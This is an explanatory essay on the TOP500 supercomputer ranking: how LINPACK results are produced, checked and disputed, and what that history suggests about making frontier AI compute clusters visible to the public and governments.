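# Public supercomputer rankings as a precedent for transparency about frontier AI compute

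## What can be known about a large computer, and who can know it

A supercomputer is a machine whose many processors work together on one large problem. Since 1993 a small group of computer scientists has published the TOP500, a ranking of the fastest supercomputers. Anyone can use it to look up how fast the computers of the US nuclear weapons laboratories run and how much electricity they draw. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the ranking began as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. The compilers made a second list later that year, found the comparison between the two valuable, and have issued a new edition every June and November since. TOP500 (2026) announced the 68th edition on 16 November. LineShine, a Chinese state machine in Shenzhen, ranks first, followed by three US Department of Energy machines.

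Most of the computers that train the leading AI models do not appear near the top of the TOP500. They belong to companies, and the public knows about them from what those companies choose to announce and what outsiders can work out. The research group Epoch AI ranks the sites in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), using satellite images, building permits and company statements. In November 2026 it put an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Stargate Abilene in Texas. None of the three is in the TOP500's top ten, where Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine belonging to a large cloud or AI company. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The older record of state computing bears on whether private AI clusters could become as visible as government machines, and how.

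Governments first wanted this kind of information for military reasons. Nuclear weapons designers simulate explosions on the largest computers they can get, and codebreakers also want large machines, so the size of a rival's computers was a clue to what its laboratories could attempt. Science ministries were less interested, but they compared their country's machines with those of others when they argued about budgets.

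For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, which they define as systems of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the speed of the leading system of the day. In their data, companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. They argue that governments increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries, which makes it harder to follow the growth of AI capabilities, judge national competitiveness or check compliance with a future international agreement. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity, but they think the shift to private ownership is robust and probably understated, since companies publish less about their systems than public owners do.

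### Chips, clusters and speed

The simplest thing an owner can disclose is the number and type of chips in a machine. Most AI training runs on specialised chips that perform many multiplications in parallel, and the Nvidia H100 has become the usual reference point. A *cluster* is a set of such chips, or of ordinary processors, joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one task.

The owner partly decides where a cluster ends. Microsoft's Eagle entered the TOP500 in November 2023 with 14,400 H100s. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich later said that this was "just a fraction of the ultimate scale of that supercomputer", as Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft deploying equivalent of five 561 petaflops supercomputers every month* reported. A data center is a different unit from a cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are within roughly 10 km of each other and share a hardware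 owner or operator, whether or not a network links them, so one site may hold several clusters.

FLOP/s measures a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. A petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18 FLOP/s.

A large computer's *peak speed* and *measured speed* are different quantities reported in the same unit. Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum for one chip multiplied by the number of chips, so an outsider who knows the chip count can calculate it without a test. Measured speed is what the machine achieves on an actual task. The TOP500 uses LINPACK, a benchmark that times the solution of a very large set of linear equations. Measured speed is always lower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and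 the shortfall varies a good deal between machines.

Ranking computers by peak speed instead of LINPACK speed can change which comes first. In the June 2026 list data of Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), LineShine leads on LINPACK with 2.198 exaflop/s, ahead of El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 1.809. El Capitan has the higher peak speed, at 2.821 exaflop/s to LineShine's 2.736. Further down the list, Maximus-02 in Buffalo has a higher peak than the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI (343 petaflop/s to 279) but a lower LINPACK speed (156 petaflop/s to 217). An owner who publishes a speed without saying which kind it is therefore discloses rather little.

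### Precision

*Precision* is how many bits a computer uses to store each number. Sixty-four bits hold about sixteen significant decimal digits. Eight bits allow only 256 different values. Pilz and colleagues compare the difference to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as "$15 billion". Shorter numbers lose detail, but they take less memory and chips can process them much faster.

Scientific simulation mostly needs 64-bit numbers because rounding errors accumulate over many steps. AI training can use much less precise numbers. Pilz and colleagues report that developers trained in 32-bit until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade and now seem to be moving to 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* already assumes 8-bit for most frontier training runs. LINPACK times 64-bit arithmetic, which AI companies hardly use.

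How much this matters is plain from two machines close together on the list. Fugaku, which started up in 2020 at the RIKEN research centre in Kobe, Japan, contains only general-purpose processors. Eagle contains AI chips. In FLOP/s, with the 8-bit figures from Pilz and colleagues and the others from the TOP500:

| | Eagle | Fugaku | Eagle's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on LINPACK, 64-bit | 5.6 × 10^17 | 4.4 × 10^17 | 1.3 times |
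| Peak, 64-bit | 8.5 × 10^17 | 5.4 × 10^17 | 1.6 times |
| Peak, 8-bit | 2.9 × 10^19 | 4.3 × 10^18 | 6.7 times |

On the benchmark the two look like near equals. For AI work Eagle is almost seven times as fast, at least on paper.

Eagle gains more than Fugaku from the switch to 8-bit numbers in the last row. Fugaku's 8-bit speed is eight times its 64-bit speed, as one would expect if the same circuits handled eight short numbers in place of one long one. Eagle's 8-bit speed is about 34 times its 64-bit speed, because the H100 has separate units for multiplying tables of low-precision numbers. Each H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 such operations per second, and 14,400 of them give 2.85 × 10^19. (Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure per chip because it assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the calculation. Epoch AI leaves out this speedup because most uses do not benefit from it.)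 The first row compares test results and the 8-bit row compares peak speeds. Switching to peak speed raises Eagle's lead from 1.3 to 1.6 times, and the rest of the increase comes from the lower precision.

LineShine ranks first on LINPACK but only fourth on HPL-MxP, a related benchmark that lets machines do much of the calculation in lower precision. It reached 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, compared with 16.7 for El Capitan. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain from lower precision to its lack of dedicated low-precision hardware.

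Epoch AI compares AI machines of different makes in *H100-equivalents*, a machine's peak 8-bit performance divided by that of one H100. Eagle, as ranked, comes to 14,400. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus, a Meta site, had reached about 760,000 by late May 2026.

### Power, place, owner and use

Electrical power is the hardest quantity for an owner to conceal, because the cooling equipment of a large site usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. However, published power figures measure different things. The TOP500 gives a machine's average draw during the benchmark, which is 42.2 megawatts for LineShine and 29.9 for Fugaku. Among machines for which Pilz and colleagues found both figures, peak demand was on average 1.5 times the average draw. Epoch AI's figure of 1,037 megawatts for New Carlisle is *IT power*, the capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding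 cooling. Epoch AI reports that cooling and other overheads raise the total by 20 to 50%, while average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. These adjustments are far too small to close the gap between New Carlisle and LineShine, but the two figures still should not be listed in the same column.

Power is also an imperfect guide to speed, since chips differ in how much work they do per watt. Epoch AI ranks New Carlisle first by power, but on the day in November 2026 when it updated that ranking, it described Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in a comparison of computing capacity, in a report summarised on its *AI data centers* page.

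The location, ownership and use of a government supercomputer are usually easy to find out. Fugaku's TOP500 entry, for example, lists an institute, a town and a web page. Eagle's entry lists a company, Microsoft, and a country, but its power field is blank. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* page, current to November 2026, has "None" in the city field. A voluntary disclosure can therefore be accurate in every number and still leave out where the machine is.

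A large computer's owner and user are often different companies. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, which Amazon owns, and OpenAI uses Stargate Abilene, which Oracle owns. Epoch AI notes that such rental arrangements are often secret, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they occupy. The TOP500 classifies a computer's purpose only by broad categories such as "Research" and "Industry", which would not distinguish a weather model from a warhead simulation, or training a new AI model from running an existing one for customers.

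### Training compute

The quantities so far describe a machine. *Training compute* describes a model: it is the total number of operations that the developer used to train it, in FLOP, without the "per second". It relates to the machine as distance relates to speed:

training compute = peak speed × fraction of peak actually achieved × duration in seconds

Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve about 40% of peak performance. At that rate, Eagle's 14,400 chips would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP if they worked on one model for 90 days. Fugaku would need about 600 days to do the same, if its processors could also sustain 40% of peak.

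A slow machine running for a long time can do as much total computation as a fast machine running briefly, so the size of a cluster does not reveal the size of the model trained on it. In practice, the largest company-owned machines between 2019 and 2025 were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required, according to Pilz and colleagues. Google DeepMind also reportedly spread the training of Gemini 1.0 over several sites, as did OpenAI for GPT-4.5. Calculating a model's training compute requires the length of the run and the number of chips used, and usually only the developer has a record of both.

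### Three questions about any disclosure

It is useful to ask three things of any channel through which such facts come out.

What outsiders can know about a large computer depends partly on whether disclosure is voluntary or mandated. Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues say companies stay away because running the benchmark takes machine time and engineers from work that earns money, and because publishing the result gives competitors information about their strategy. A legal duty to disclose removes the choice, but only for those within its jurisdiction.

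Another question is whether the information goes to the public or only to a government. A confidential filing may contain far more than any company would publish, but researchers, journalists and other states may learn nothing from it.

The last question is whether anybody checks what owners report. An owner may overstate a machine for prestige or understate it to avoid attention, and a legal duty to report a number does not make it correct. Someone can examine the answer a benchmark run produces, but a statement about what a machine is used for may be almost impossible to verify from outside.

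The answers vary independently of one another, as the four main channels show.

| Channel | Who reports | Voluntary or mandated | Who learns of it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 | Owner or manufacturer | Voluntary | The public | The compilers, who cross-check entries but do not inspect sites |
| Procurement records | The public body that buys the machine | Mandated by purchasing rules | The public, apart from sensitive parts | The buyer, through acceptance tests, and government auditors |
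| Export notifications | The seller | Mandated above a threshold | A government | Licensing officials, sometimes with a visit to the site |
| AI reporting rules | The AI developer or cluster owner | Mandated where such a law is in force | Mostly a government authority | The authority, usually through requests for documents |

A single machine can appear in several of these channels. El Capitan is in the TOP500, and it is also in US purchasing records because a public laboratory bought it. A company that buys American chips for a cluster in the United States creates neither a public contract nor an export notification. Unless the company publishes something or an AI reporting rule applies to it, outsiders have only the kind of evidence that Epoch AI collects, such as the permit for the backup generators and the fans on the roof.

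## How the TOP500 list is made and checked

The TOP500 replaced yearly figures on the worldwide supercomputer market that Hans Meuer, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, had published since 1986. A supercomputer then almost always meant a *vector computer*, such as the Cray Y-MP, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Meuer could therefore describe the market by counting the vector computers that each manufacturer had installed. *The Mannheim Supercomputer Statistics 1986-1992* (Meuer 1994) explains that the manufacturers supplied the data, and that he could check them in Europe and, apart from classified sites, in the United States, but had "no real chance" of doing so in Japan. For each Japanese company, he averaged what it reported about itself and what its rivals reported about it.

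A count of vector computers like this one gives each manufacturer's market share. Cray Research's share fell from 63% in 1986 to 57% in 1992 while Fujitsu's rose from 16% to 27%, according to *Worldwide Statistics 1986-1992* (1994), a chapter of the same report. These shares do not measure computing power, since the smallest model counted for as much as the largest, and the Japanese totals included many entry-level machines. The count also left out *massively parallel* machines, built from large numbers of processors, which manufacturers were selling as substitutes for vector computers by the early 1990s. *The TOP500 Project* (Meuer, 2000) gives this omission as the main reason for starting a new kind of list.

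Meuer and his Mannheim colleague Erich Strohmaier wanted a definition of a supercomputer that did not depend on its design and that would keep pace with faster hardware. According to Strohmaier's *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture*, they decided to call the 500 most powerful computers in the world supercomputers. They chose 500 because earlier surveys had found between 500 and 1,000 large vector machines. A machine drops out when enough faster ones arrive, without any change to the definition. By June 2026 a computer needed 2.66 petaflop/s to get in, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Ranking by speed also let people add up the installed computing power, follow its growth and see which sites held most of it.

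The founders of the TOP500 list measured speed with LINPACK because it was the only benchmark with results for nearly all the machines they wanted to rank. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the benchmark as "in some sense, an accident". LINPACK was originally a library of programs for solving linear equations. Its 1979 user's guide had an appendix showing how long 23 computers took to solve 100 equations, so that users could estimate the time for their own problems. Jack Dongarra, later at the University of Tennessee, kept adding results, more or less as a hobby. The first list appeared in June 1993 in *TOP500 Supercomputer Sites* (Dongarra, Meuer and Strohmaier, 1993). The list has depended on volunteers from the start. According to TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives*, the first data came from published lists and from a questionnaire filled in by manufacturers, scientists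 and other people on the internet.

### From a benchmark run to an entry

A submitter, either the machine's owner or its manufacturer, runs a program called HPL (High Performance LINPACK). HPL generates n linear equations in n unknowns, with random coefficients, and solves them. In matrix notation, it finds the x for which Ax = b, where A is an n by n table of numbers and b is a column of n numbers.

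HPL solves the equations by elimination, the method taught in schools. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others so that one unknown after another drops out. Before each step it swaps rows so that it always divides by the largest number available, which limits the rounding errors; this is *partial pivoting*. Once k unknowns have gone, a block of (n − k) by (n − k) coefficients remains, and the next step performs one multiplication and one subtraction on roughly every number in it. Adding up 2(n − k)² over all the steps gives about (2/3)n³. Working back through the simplified equations to recover the unknowns takes about 2n² operations more, so that

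operations ≈ (2/3)n³ + 2n²

HPL splits the matrix into blocks, usually between 32 and 256 numbers wide, and distributes them among the processors, which have to exchange results at every step.

The submitter chooses n, the number of equations to solve, and the choice affects the score. Arithmetic grows with the cube of n while the amount of data grows only with its square, so on a large problem the processors spend more of their time calculating and less communicating. The fastest machine of 1993, a Fujitsu computer called NWT, reached 124.5 gigaflop/s (billions of operations per second) with 31,920 equations but only half that speed with 11,950. TOP500 advises submitters to use the largest problem that fits in memory and suggests filling about 80% of the memory. If the problem is too large, the machine has to move data to and from disk and slows down sharply.

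HPL calculates the number of operations from n, rather than counting them as the machine runs, and divides by the time taken. For this reason, TOP500's call for submissions restricts the method. Submitters may rewrite the software, but it must use elimination with partial pivoting and perform (2/3)n³ operations, give or take terms of order n². Strassen's method, a shortcut for multiplying matrices, needs only about n^2.82 operations, so a machine using it would get credit for operations it never performed. The editors also exclude programs that solve the equations in low precision and then refine the answer, and programs that imitate floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers.

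At the end HPL puts its solution back into the equations and calculates how far off it is:

scaled error = ‖Ax − b‖ / (ε × (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n)

The double bars stand for the largest absolute value in a vector, or the largest row sum of absolute values in a matrix. The symbol ε is the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, about 10^-16. HPL prints "PASSED" if the result is below a set limit. SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, a guide for a student computing contest, shows sample output with a scaled error of 0.002. A solution computed only in 32-bit arithmetic would fail by a wide margin. The check also takes little computation, because multiplying A by x takes only 2n² operations. The test cannot confirm how long the run took or how many processors took part.

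The sample output also shows how an outsider can check a reported speed. It lists n as 102,144 and the time as 514.92 seconds. For that n, the formula gives 7.1 × 10^14 operations, and dividing by the time gives 1,380 gigaflop/s, the figure HPL printed.

The submitter then fills in a web form with the manufacturer, model, customer, location, year of installation, field of application, number of processors and memory. The main results are the measured speed, called Rmax, and Nmax, the problem size that produced it. The entry also shows the peak speed, or Rpeak, which TOP500 calculates from the advertised clock rate, although some processors can briefly run faster (TOP500, 2026). Reporting power consumption is optional. The machine must be installed by 12 June for the June list or by 1 November for the November list.

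### El Capitan's run, worked through

In the June 2026 data of Meuer and colleagues, El Capitan has an Nmax of 24,768,000 and an Rmax of 1.809 exaflop/s. These two numbers are enough to reconstruct the run:

- Operations: (2/3) × 24,768,000³ ≈ 1.01 × 10^22. The 2n² term adds only about 10^15, which El Capitan could do in under a millisecond at the same rate.
- Time: 1.01 × 10^22 ÷ 1.809 × 10^18 ≈ 5,600 seconds, or 1 hour 33 minutes.
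- Memory: 24,768,000² numbers of 8 bytes each ≈ 4.9 × 10^15 bytes, or 4.9 petabytes.

HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* puts the installed memory at 5.4375 petabytes. That figure uses units based on powers of two, so it equals about 6.1 × 10^15 bytes. The matrix therefore filled about 80% of the memory, as TOP500 recommends. The entry also lists a power draw of 29.7 megawatts, so the 93-minute run used about 46 megawatt-hours. By the same arithmetic, Fujitsu's NWT needed about three minutes and 8 gigabytes in 1993. The test now takes far longer, even on much faster machines, because memory has grown so much, and this adds to the cost of entering.

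Owners can repeat the test to update a system's entry. TOP500 first listed El Capitan in November 2024 at 1.742 exaflop/s with 11.04 million cores. The current figure comes from a run with 11.34 million cores. Measured speed rose by 3.8% between the two entries and peak speed by 2.7%, so part of the gain came from running the hardware more efficiently.

### What the editors check

TOP500 asks people who report results to send Dongarra the output of the LINPACK program as basic proof, along with details of the computer, the compiler and the site. They must also declare that their information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The editors can leave out or remove any entry without giving a reason, and they reserve the right to verify LINPACK results independently.

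For routine checks, the list's compilers compare different sources and draw a random sample of the 500 systems. They then ask whoever supplied the data on each sampled system to put them in direct contact with the site to confirm the details. TOP500 describes the result as basic information about the quality of the list as a whole. Much like an auditor's sample of invoices, this check can reveal a general problem but may miss a particular false entry.

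Some of the rules restrict which existing machines can be listed. Systems at a manufacturer's own sites may make up at most 5% of that manufacturer's total performance on the list. The editors exclude machines assembled only to run LINPACK, and they expect a system to stay in use for an extended period.

An invented speed for a known machine would be fairly easy to spot, since the editors can compare Nmax with the memory and Rmax with the peak speed of the chips. It is harder to check that the machine is configured as claimed. *HPC Under the Covers* (Trader, 2018) reports that Strohmaier told reporters in 2018 that the editors found this difficult. Trader considered hundreds of site visits under confidentiality agreements plainly unfeasible.

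Some Rmax values don't come from a run on the machine listed. According to TOP500's description of the list, when no measurement was available, the editors sometimes interpolated between two measured sizes of the same model or adjusted a result for a different clock speed. If they had no data for a model, they used the speed of the next smaller system measured. This last rule understates a machine's speed, which is probably the safer error in a ranking people enter for prestige. But it also means the editors long ago accepted that a result from one computer could stand for another.

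### Grading the power figures

Measuring the electricity use of a machine with thousands of *nodes* (its separate computing units) is a job in itself, and many sites do not have meters on all of them. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, drawn up together with several energy-efficiency groups, defines three levels of quality:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
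|---|---|---|---|
| Computing nodes metered | 40 kW, or a tenth of the machine* | An eighth of the machine* | All |
| Network | Metered or estimated | Metered or estimated | Metered |
| Other parts in use, such as storage | Not required | Metered or estimated | Metered |
| Permitted meter error | 5% | 2% | 1% |

*Or a fixed minimum of nodes or kilowatts, if that is larger.

Submitters at Levels 1 and 2 may meter part of a machine and extrapolate to the whole. If they estimate the power consumption of the network or another component, they must use the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications, so the estimate tends to be too high. The 40 kW option at Level 1 lets submitters with large systems meter a small share of the hardware, little more than a thousandth for a machine the size of El Capitan. El Capitan's 2024 entry is at Level 2, which requires metering at least an eighth.

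In conference slides, Feng (2021), a founder of the Green500 efficiency ranking, counted 42 entries at Level 2 or 3 in June 2021, up from 23 three years earlier. Among the sites he quotes, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre wanted to make Level 3 the only option because it was no harder than the others, while Fujitsu's Numazu plant said its infrastructure made Level 3 too difficult. Many owners report no power figure. In June 2026 the figure was missing for five of the twenty fastest machines, including ExxonMobil's Discovery 6 and the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI.

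### Anonymous, classified and duplicate entries

The call for submissions asks for the customer's full name, but the published list does not always give it. In *Distortions, Trends and Quirks in the June 2018 TOP500 List*, an article on TOP500's website, Jones (2018) counted 283 anonymous entries out of 500. About 238 of these belonged to cloud, web-hosting and IT-service companies. Jones considered the other 45 to be genuine supercomputing installations and sometimes guessed the owner. For example, he thought the Italian entry listed as "Energy Company (A)" was probably Eni. He also found that 97% of entries on the full list did not specify an application area. Strohmaier said in 2018 that the editors knew "reasonably well" who was using the anonymous systems. Trader defended anonymous listing on the grounds that industrial companies would not take part without it.

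A machine used for classified work can still appear on the list. El Capitan, for example, belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory and is listed under "Research". In a 2003 article, Strohmaier ranked computing centers and noted that he had left out classified sites, so his data must have included some. Other owners never submit their machines, and the editors cannot list a computer that nobody tells them about.

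The sharpest dispute was over duplicate entries. Jones found that 124 of the 500 entries in June 2018 were identical copies of others. A manufacturer would run HPL on one system, sell several with the same configuration and submit an entry for each sale. Lenovo had the most entries of any manufacturer, 117, but 56 of them were duplicates. Without duplicates, the list would have had 376 entries, and HPE would have led Lenovo by 62 to 61. Jones argued that a list meant to track market share needs to include every machine sold, but that the duplicates make it a poor guide to which sites are buying supercomputers and what for.

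Trader traced duplicates back to at least 2010 and noted that Lenovo had not, as far as anyone knew, broken any rules. The rules support this. The editors require a "general purpose" system, meaning one able to solve a range of scientific problems, and a web-hosting company's cluster can meet that requirement even if it is never used for science. The call for submissions also doesn't mention copies. Manufacturers also divided single large installations into several entries to get a higher count, and sometimes recombined the parts later to keep them from falling off the list. The editors responded by freezing configurations, so a system entered as several parts can't be recombined later.

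Some installations were still divided into several entries after this. ServeTheHome's *June 2023 Top500 Grasping with Relevance at ISC 2023* (2023) reports that 19 of the 44 new systems on the June 2023 list were Lenovo clusters at a single site belonging to an unnamed "Software Company". It argues that these entries made Lenovo the largest vendor and inflated the number of new US systems. The top ten were unaffected. Totals by manufacturer or country are therefore much less reliable than the ranking of the largest machines, which are mostly well-known systems at named sites.

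### Is LINPACK the right test?

Another criticism is that LINPACK measures how fast a computer does arithmetic, while many scientific programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or other processors. William Kramer was deputy director of the project that built the Blue Waters supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. In *Top problems with the TOP500*, Kramer (2012) argued that the ranking led centers to buy the wrong computers, spending too much on processors that raised the LINPACK score and too little on memory and storage. He wrote that Blue Waters could have had three to four times the peak speed for the same price if the center had bought only graphics processors and very little memory. That machine, he wrote, would almost certainly have topped the list for some time, but many science teams would have found it very hard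 to program. He also complained that the list mostly measured how much money a site had, and wanted each entry to include the system's cost.

NCSA announced that it would not submit Blue Waters to the list "this fall or any other time". The National Science Foundation, which funded the machine, approved the decision. In a presentation the following year, Kramer (2013) nevertheless reported a sustained speed of 1.31 petaflop/s, based on 12 tests with complete scientific applications. He also claimed that 13 years of data from NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing center, showed no correlation between TOP500 results and sustained performance. Blue Waters was well known, but anyone who relied on the list alone would have missed it. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) still named NCSA among the centers that boycott the list.

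Thomas Schulthess, director of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, made a similar case at a 2018 panel, Trader reported. On paper, China's Sunway TaihuLight was about five times as fast as his center's Piz Daint, but Piz Daint was two to three times faster on a standard test from weather and climate modeling. He thought the community should set scientific goals, such as the number of simulated years per day for a given problem, and measure machines against those.

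Steve Scott, then chief technology officer of the supercomputer manufacturer Cray, replied that he agreed scientifically but not practically. He argued that changing the measure would invalidate the historical record, so the editors could add to LINPACK but not replace it. He accepted that the list had caused "some bad behavior", with some buyers choosing machines to rank higher and others refusing to submit. Scott's point about the record is strong. LineShine in 2026 is about 18 million times as fast as Fujitsu's NWT was in 1993, and the comparison is meaningful because both machines solved the same kind of problem under the same rules. A test built from current applications would need replacing as the applications changed. Kramer's objection is about buying computers, for which LINPACK is a poor guide. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* states that the result does not reflect a system's overall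 performance, "as no single number ever can".

The editors have added to the list as Scott suggested. Dice's *Alternative to Top500 List in the Works* (2013) reported that Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories was working on an alternative benchmark. Heroux and Dongarra then produced HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), which solves equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. Such equations are typical of physical simulations, where each point in space interacts only with its neighbours. The processors do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so memory and network speed matter most.

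HPL-MxP allows the lower-precision arithmetic that the HPL rules forbid. The Green500 divides the ordinary HPL result by the power consumed. Its organisers have merged their data collection with the TOP500's, so owners submit everything through one web page (TOP500, 2024).

El Capitan's results vary widely by benchmark. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025) reports 1.809 exaflop/s on HPL but only 0.0174, less than 1% of that, on HPCG, where memory limits performance. On HPL-MxP, which allows low precision, the machine reaches 16.7 exaflop/s, about nine times its HPL speed. On the Green500 measure it achieves 60.9 gigaflop/s per watt, less than the 73.3 of KAIROS, a French machine with under a five-hundredth of its speed. Small systems have an advantage on this measure because efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system grows.

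The order of machines also changes on HPCG. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), Fugaku ranked ninth on HPL in June 2026 but third on HPCG, ahead of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier, which is three times as fast on HPL. Eni's HPC7 beat Argonne National Laboratory's Aurora on HPCG, though HPC7 is little more than half as fast on HPL. These extra results are voluntary, like the HPL results, and fewer owners submit them. JUPITER, the fifth-fastest computer on the list, had no HPCG result.

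## What the list showed about state computing power

Americans learned from a LINPACK result in April 2002 that the world's fastest computer was in Japan. The Earth Simulator, which NEC built in Yokohama for climate and earthquake research, had reached 35.6 teraflop/s (trillions of operations per second), compared with about 7 for ASCI White, the fastest American machine. Jack Dongarra announced the result, and John Markoff reported it in the New York Times on 20 April. Farber (2002) forwarded the story to a mailing list as *Japanese Computer Is World's Fastest, as U.S. "Falls Back"*. Markoff wrote that the Earth Simulator matched the 20 fastest American computers combined. Dongarra compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, saying, "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands."

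The list came out two months later. TOP500 (2002) put the Earth Simulator at 35.86 teraflop/s and Lawrence Livermore's ASCI White at 7.2. Route Fifty's *U.S. gains in supercomputing but loses top spot* (2002) noted that the Japanese machine was faster than the next 12 combined. CBS News' *World's Fastest Computer* wrongly reported that no machine outside the United States had led before. Fujitsu's NWT had led in 1993. The size of the gap was new, though. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls the jump unparalleled in the history of the list, and the Earth Simulator stayed first for five editions.

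### Washington's response

The Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds computing for civilian research, declared in *Reasserting U.S. Leadership in Scientific Computation* that the United States had "lost the lead in climate science research". It based this on its estimate that climate programs ran 10 to 100 times faster on the Earth Simulator than on its own machines. The gap on LINPACK was only fivefold. A staff briefing for a House hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *Supercomputing* (2003), suggests why the gaps differed. Typical scientific programs used 5 to 10% of an American supercomputer's theoretical speed, but most could use 30 to 50% of the Earth Simulator's. The ranking therefore understated Japan's lead in climate computing, the field for which it had built the machine.

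The House Science Committee held a hearing on 16 July 2003 on whether the United States was losing its lead in supercomputing. According to a National Science Foundation summary, *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on U.S. Leadership in Supercomputing* (2003), the Earth Simulator's first place on the TOP500 worried members. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said "we are not at a point of crisis", because Americans still made and used most of the world's supercomputers. The witnesses included the head of the Office of Science and the director of NCSA, whose organisations stood to gain from higher spending.

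More money followed. For fiscal year 2004 the President requested about $173 million for the Office of Science's computing research. The House voted for $213 million and the Senate for $183 million, and negotiators settled on $203 million, as Government Executive's *House, Senate split difference on Energy supercomputing funds* (2003) reported. The House Appropriations Committee wanted the extra money to buy more capacity for existing users and to begin research on new designs. A year later it recommended another $30 million above the request, this time towards a "leadership-class" supercomputer, and complained that no other civilian agency had asked for an increase. These sums were modest compared with the $862.6 million that eleven agencies together had budgeted for high-performance computing in fiscal 2003.

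Congress also passed a law. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004) contained a finding that the United States "no longer has a clear lead" after the Earth Simulator. The bill's sponsor, Judy Biggert, had the findings removed in committee, and the U.S. Congress text of 30 November 2004 omits them. The ranking did influence the committee's report on the bill, the House Committee on Science's *Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004* (2004). In it, members said they wanted American researchers to have computers that would rank among the top few in the world, both on tests such as LINPACK and on real scientific programs. Their version authorised $165 million in spending over three years, though Congress has to provide the money separately.

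The House briefing described "serious self-evaluation" at the Energy Department after the Earth Simulator's unveiling. The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to assess American supercomputing, and the Senate then told the department to have the council examine the nuclear weapons computing program too. The resulting study, *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), called the Earth Simulator a wake-up call. In the conference slides *Current State of HPC in the United States* (2010), Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory credited that study and a White House task force with the condition of American supercomputing at the time.

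It is harder to say how much the *ranking* contributed, apart from the machine. The Energy Department could compare climate programs without any list, and Japan had been open about a project costing at least $350 million. Congress didn't need a ranking to care about supercomputers either. It passed a High-Performance Computing Act in 1991, two years before the first TOP500, and in 1996 it stopped a federally funded research center from buying an NEC machine. The list gave people outside the field a comparison they could follow and gave the committee a standard to write down.

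American machines had already retaken first place when the President signed the 2004 law, so the law cannot have put them there. Route Fifty's *U.S. regains supercomputer lead on Top 500 list* (2004) reported their return and quoted a co-chair of the National Research Council study, who thought the location of the fastest machine was no sign of gaining or losing leadership. According to the article, the council's coming report would warn that the government might be wasting research money on a supercomputer arms war.

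### China in first place

In November 2010 China's Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, took first place with 2.57 petaflop/s, 46% faster than Jaguar at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The news again came out before the list. SIAM News' *Chinese Supercomputer Emerges at Head of Latest Top500 List* (2010) noted that the New York Times had all but announced the result two weeks earlier. Newspapers called it a "Sputnik moment". President Obama made the same comparison in a December speech, quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), in which he said China had "the fastest trains and the fastest supercomputer in the world". AIP also reported that he mentioned the computer in his State of the Union address the following month. Los Angeles Times' *Will Obama's 'Sputnik moment' fly?* (2011) said Obama was appealing to both pride and fear.

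Dona Crawford, who ran computing at Lawrence Livermore, gave a more careful account in a public talk that February, which the laboratory published as *Dona Crawford addresses China's rise as supercomputing power* (2011). She said China had surpassed the United States on the TOP500 but not by any broader measure. Tianhe-1A used chips from Nvidia, a Californian company. The United States had 274 of the 500 systems to China's 41, and American companies had made 90% of them. She worried about the future because China had budgeted $2 billion over five years for a new generation of machines, while the United States had a plan for exascale computers (those reaching at least one exaflop/s) but no money for it.

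The President mentioned the ranking in speeches within weeks, but its effect on spending is doubtful. Computerworld New Zealand wrote after the State of the Union that only the coming budget would show how the message affected spending, and the exascale plan still had no funding when Crawford spoke a month later.

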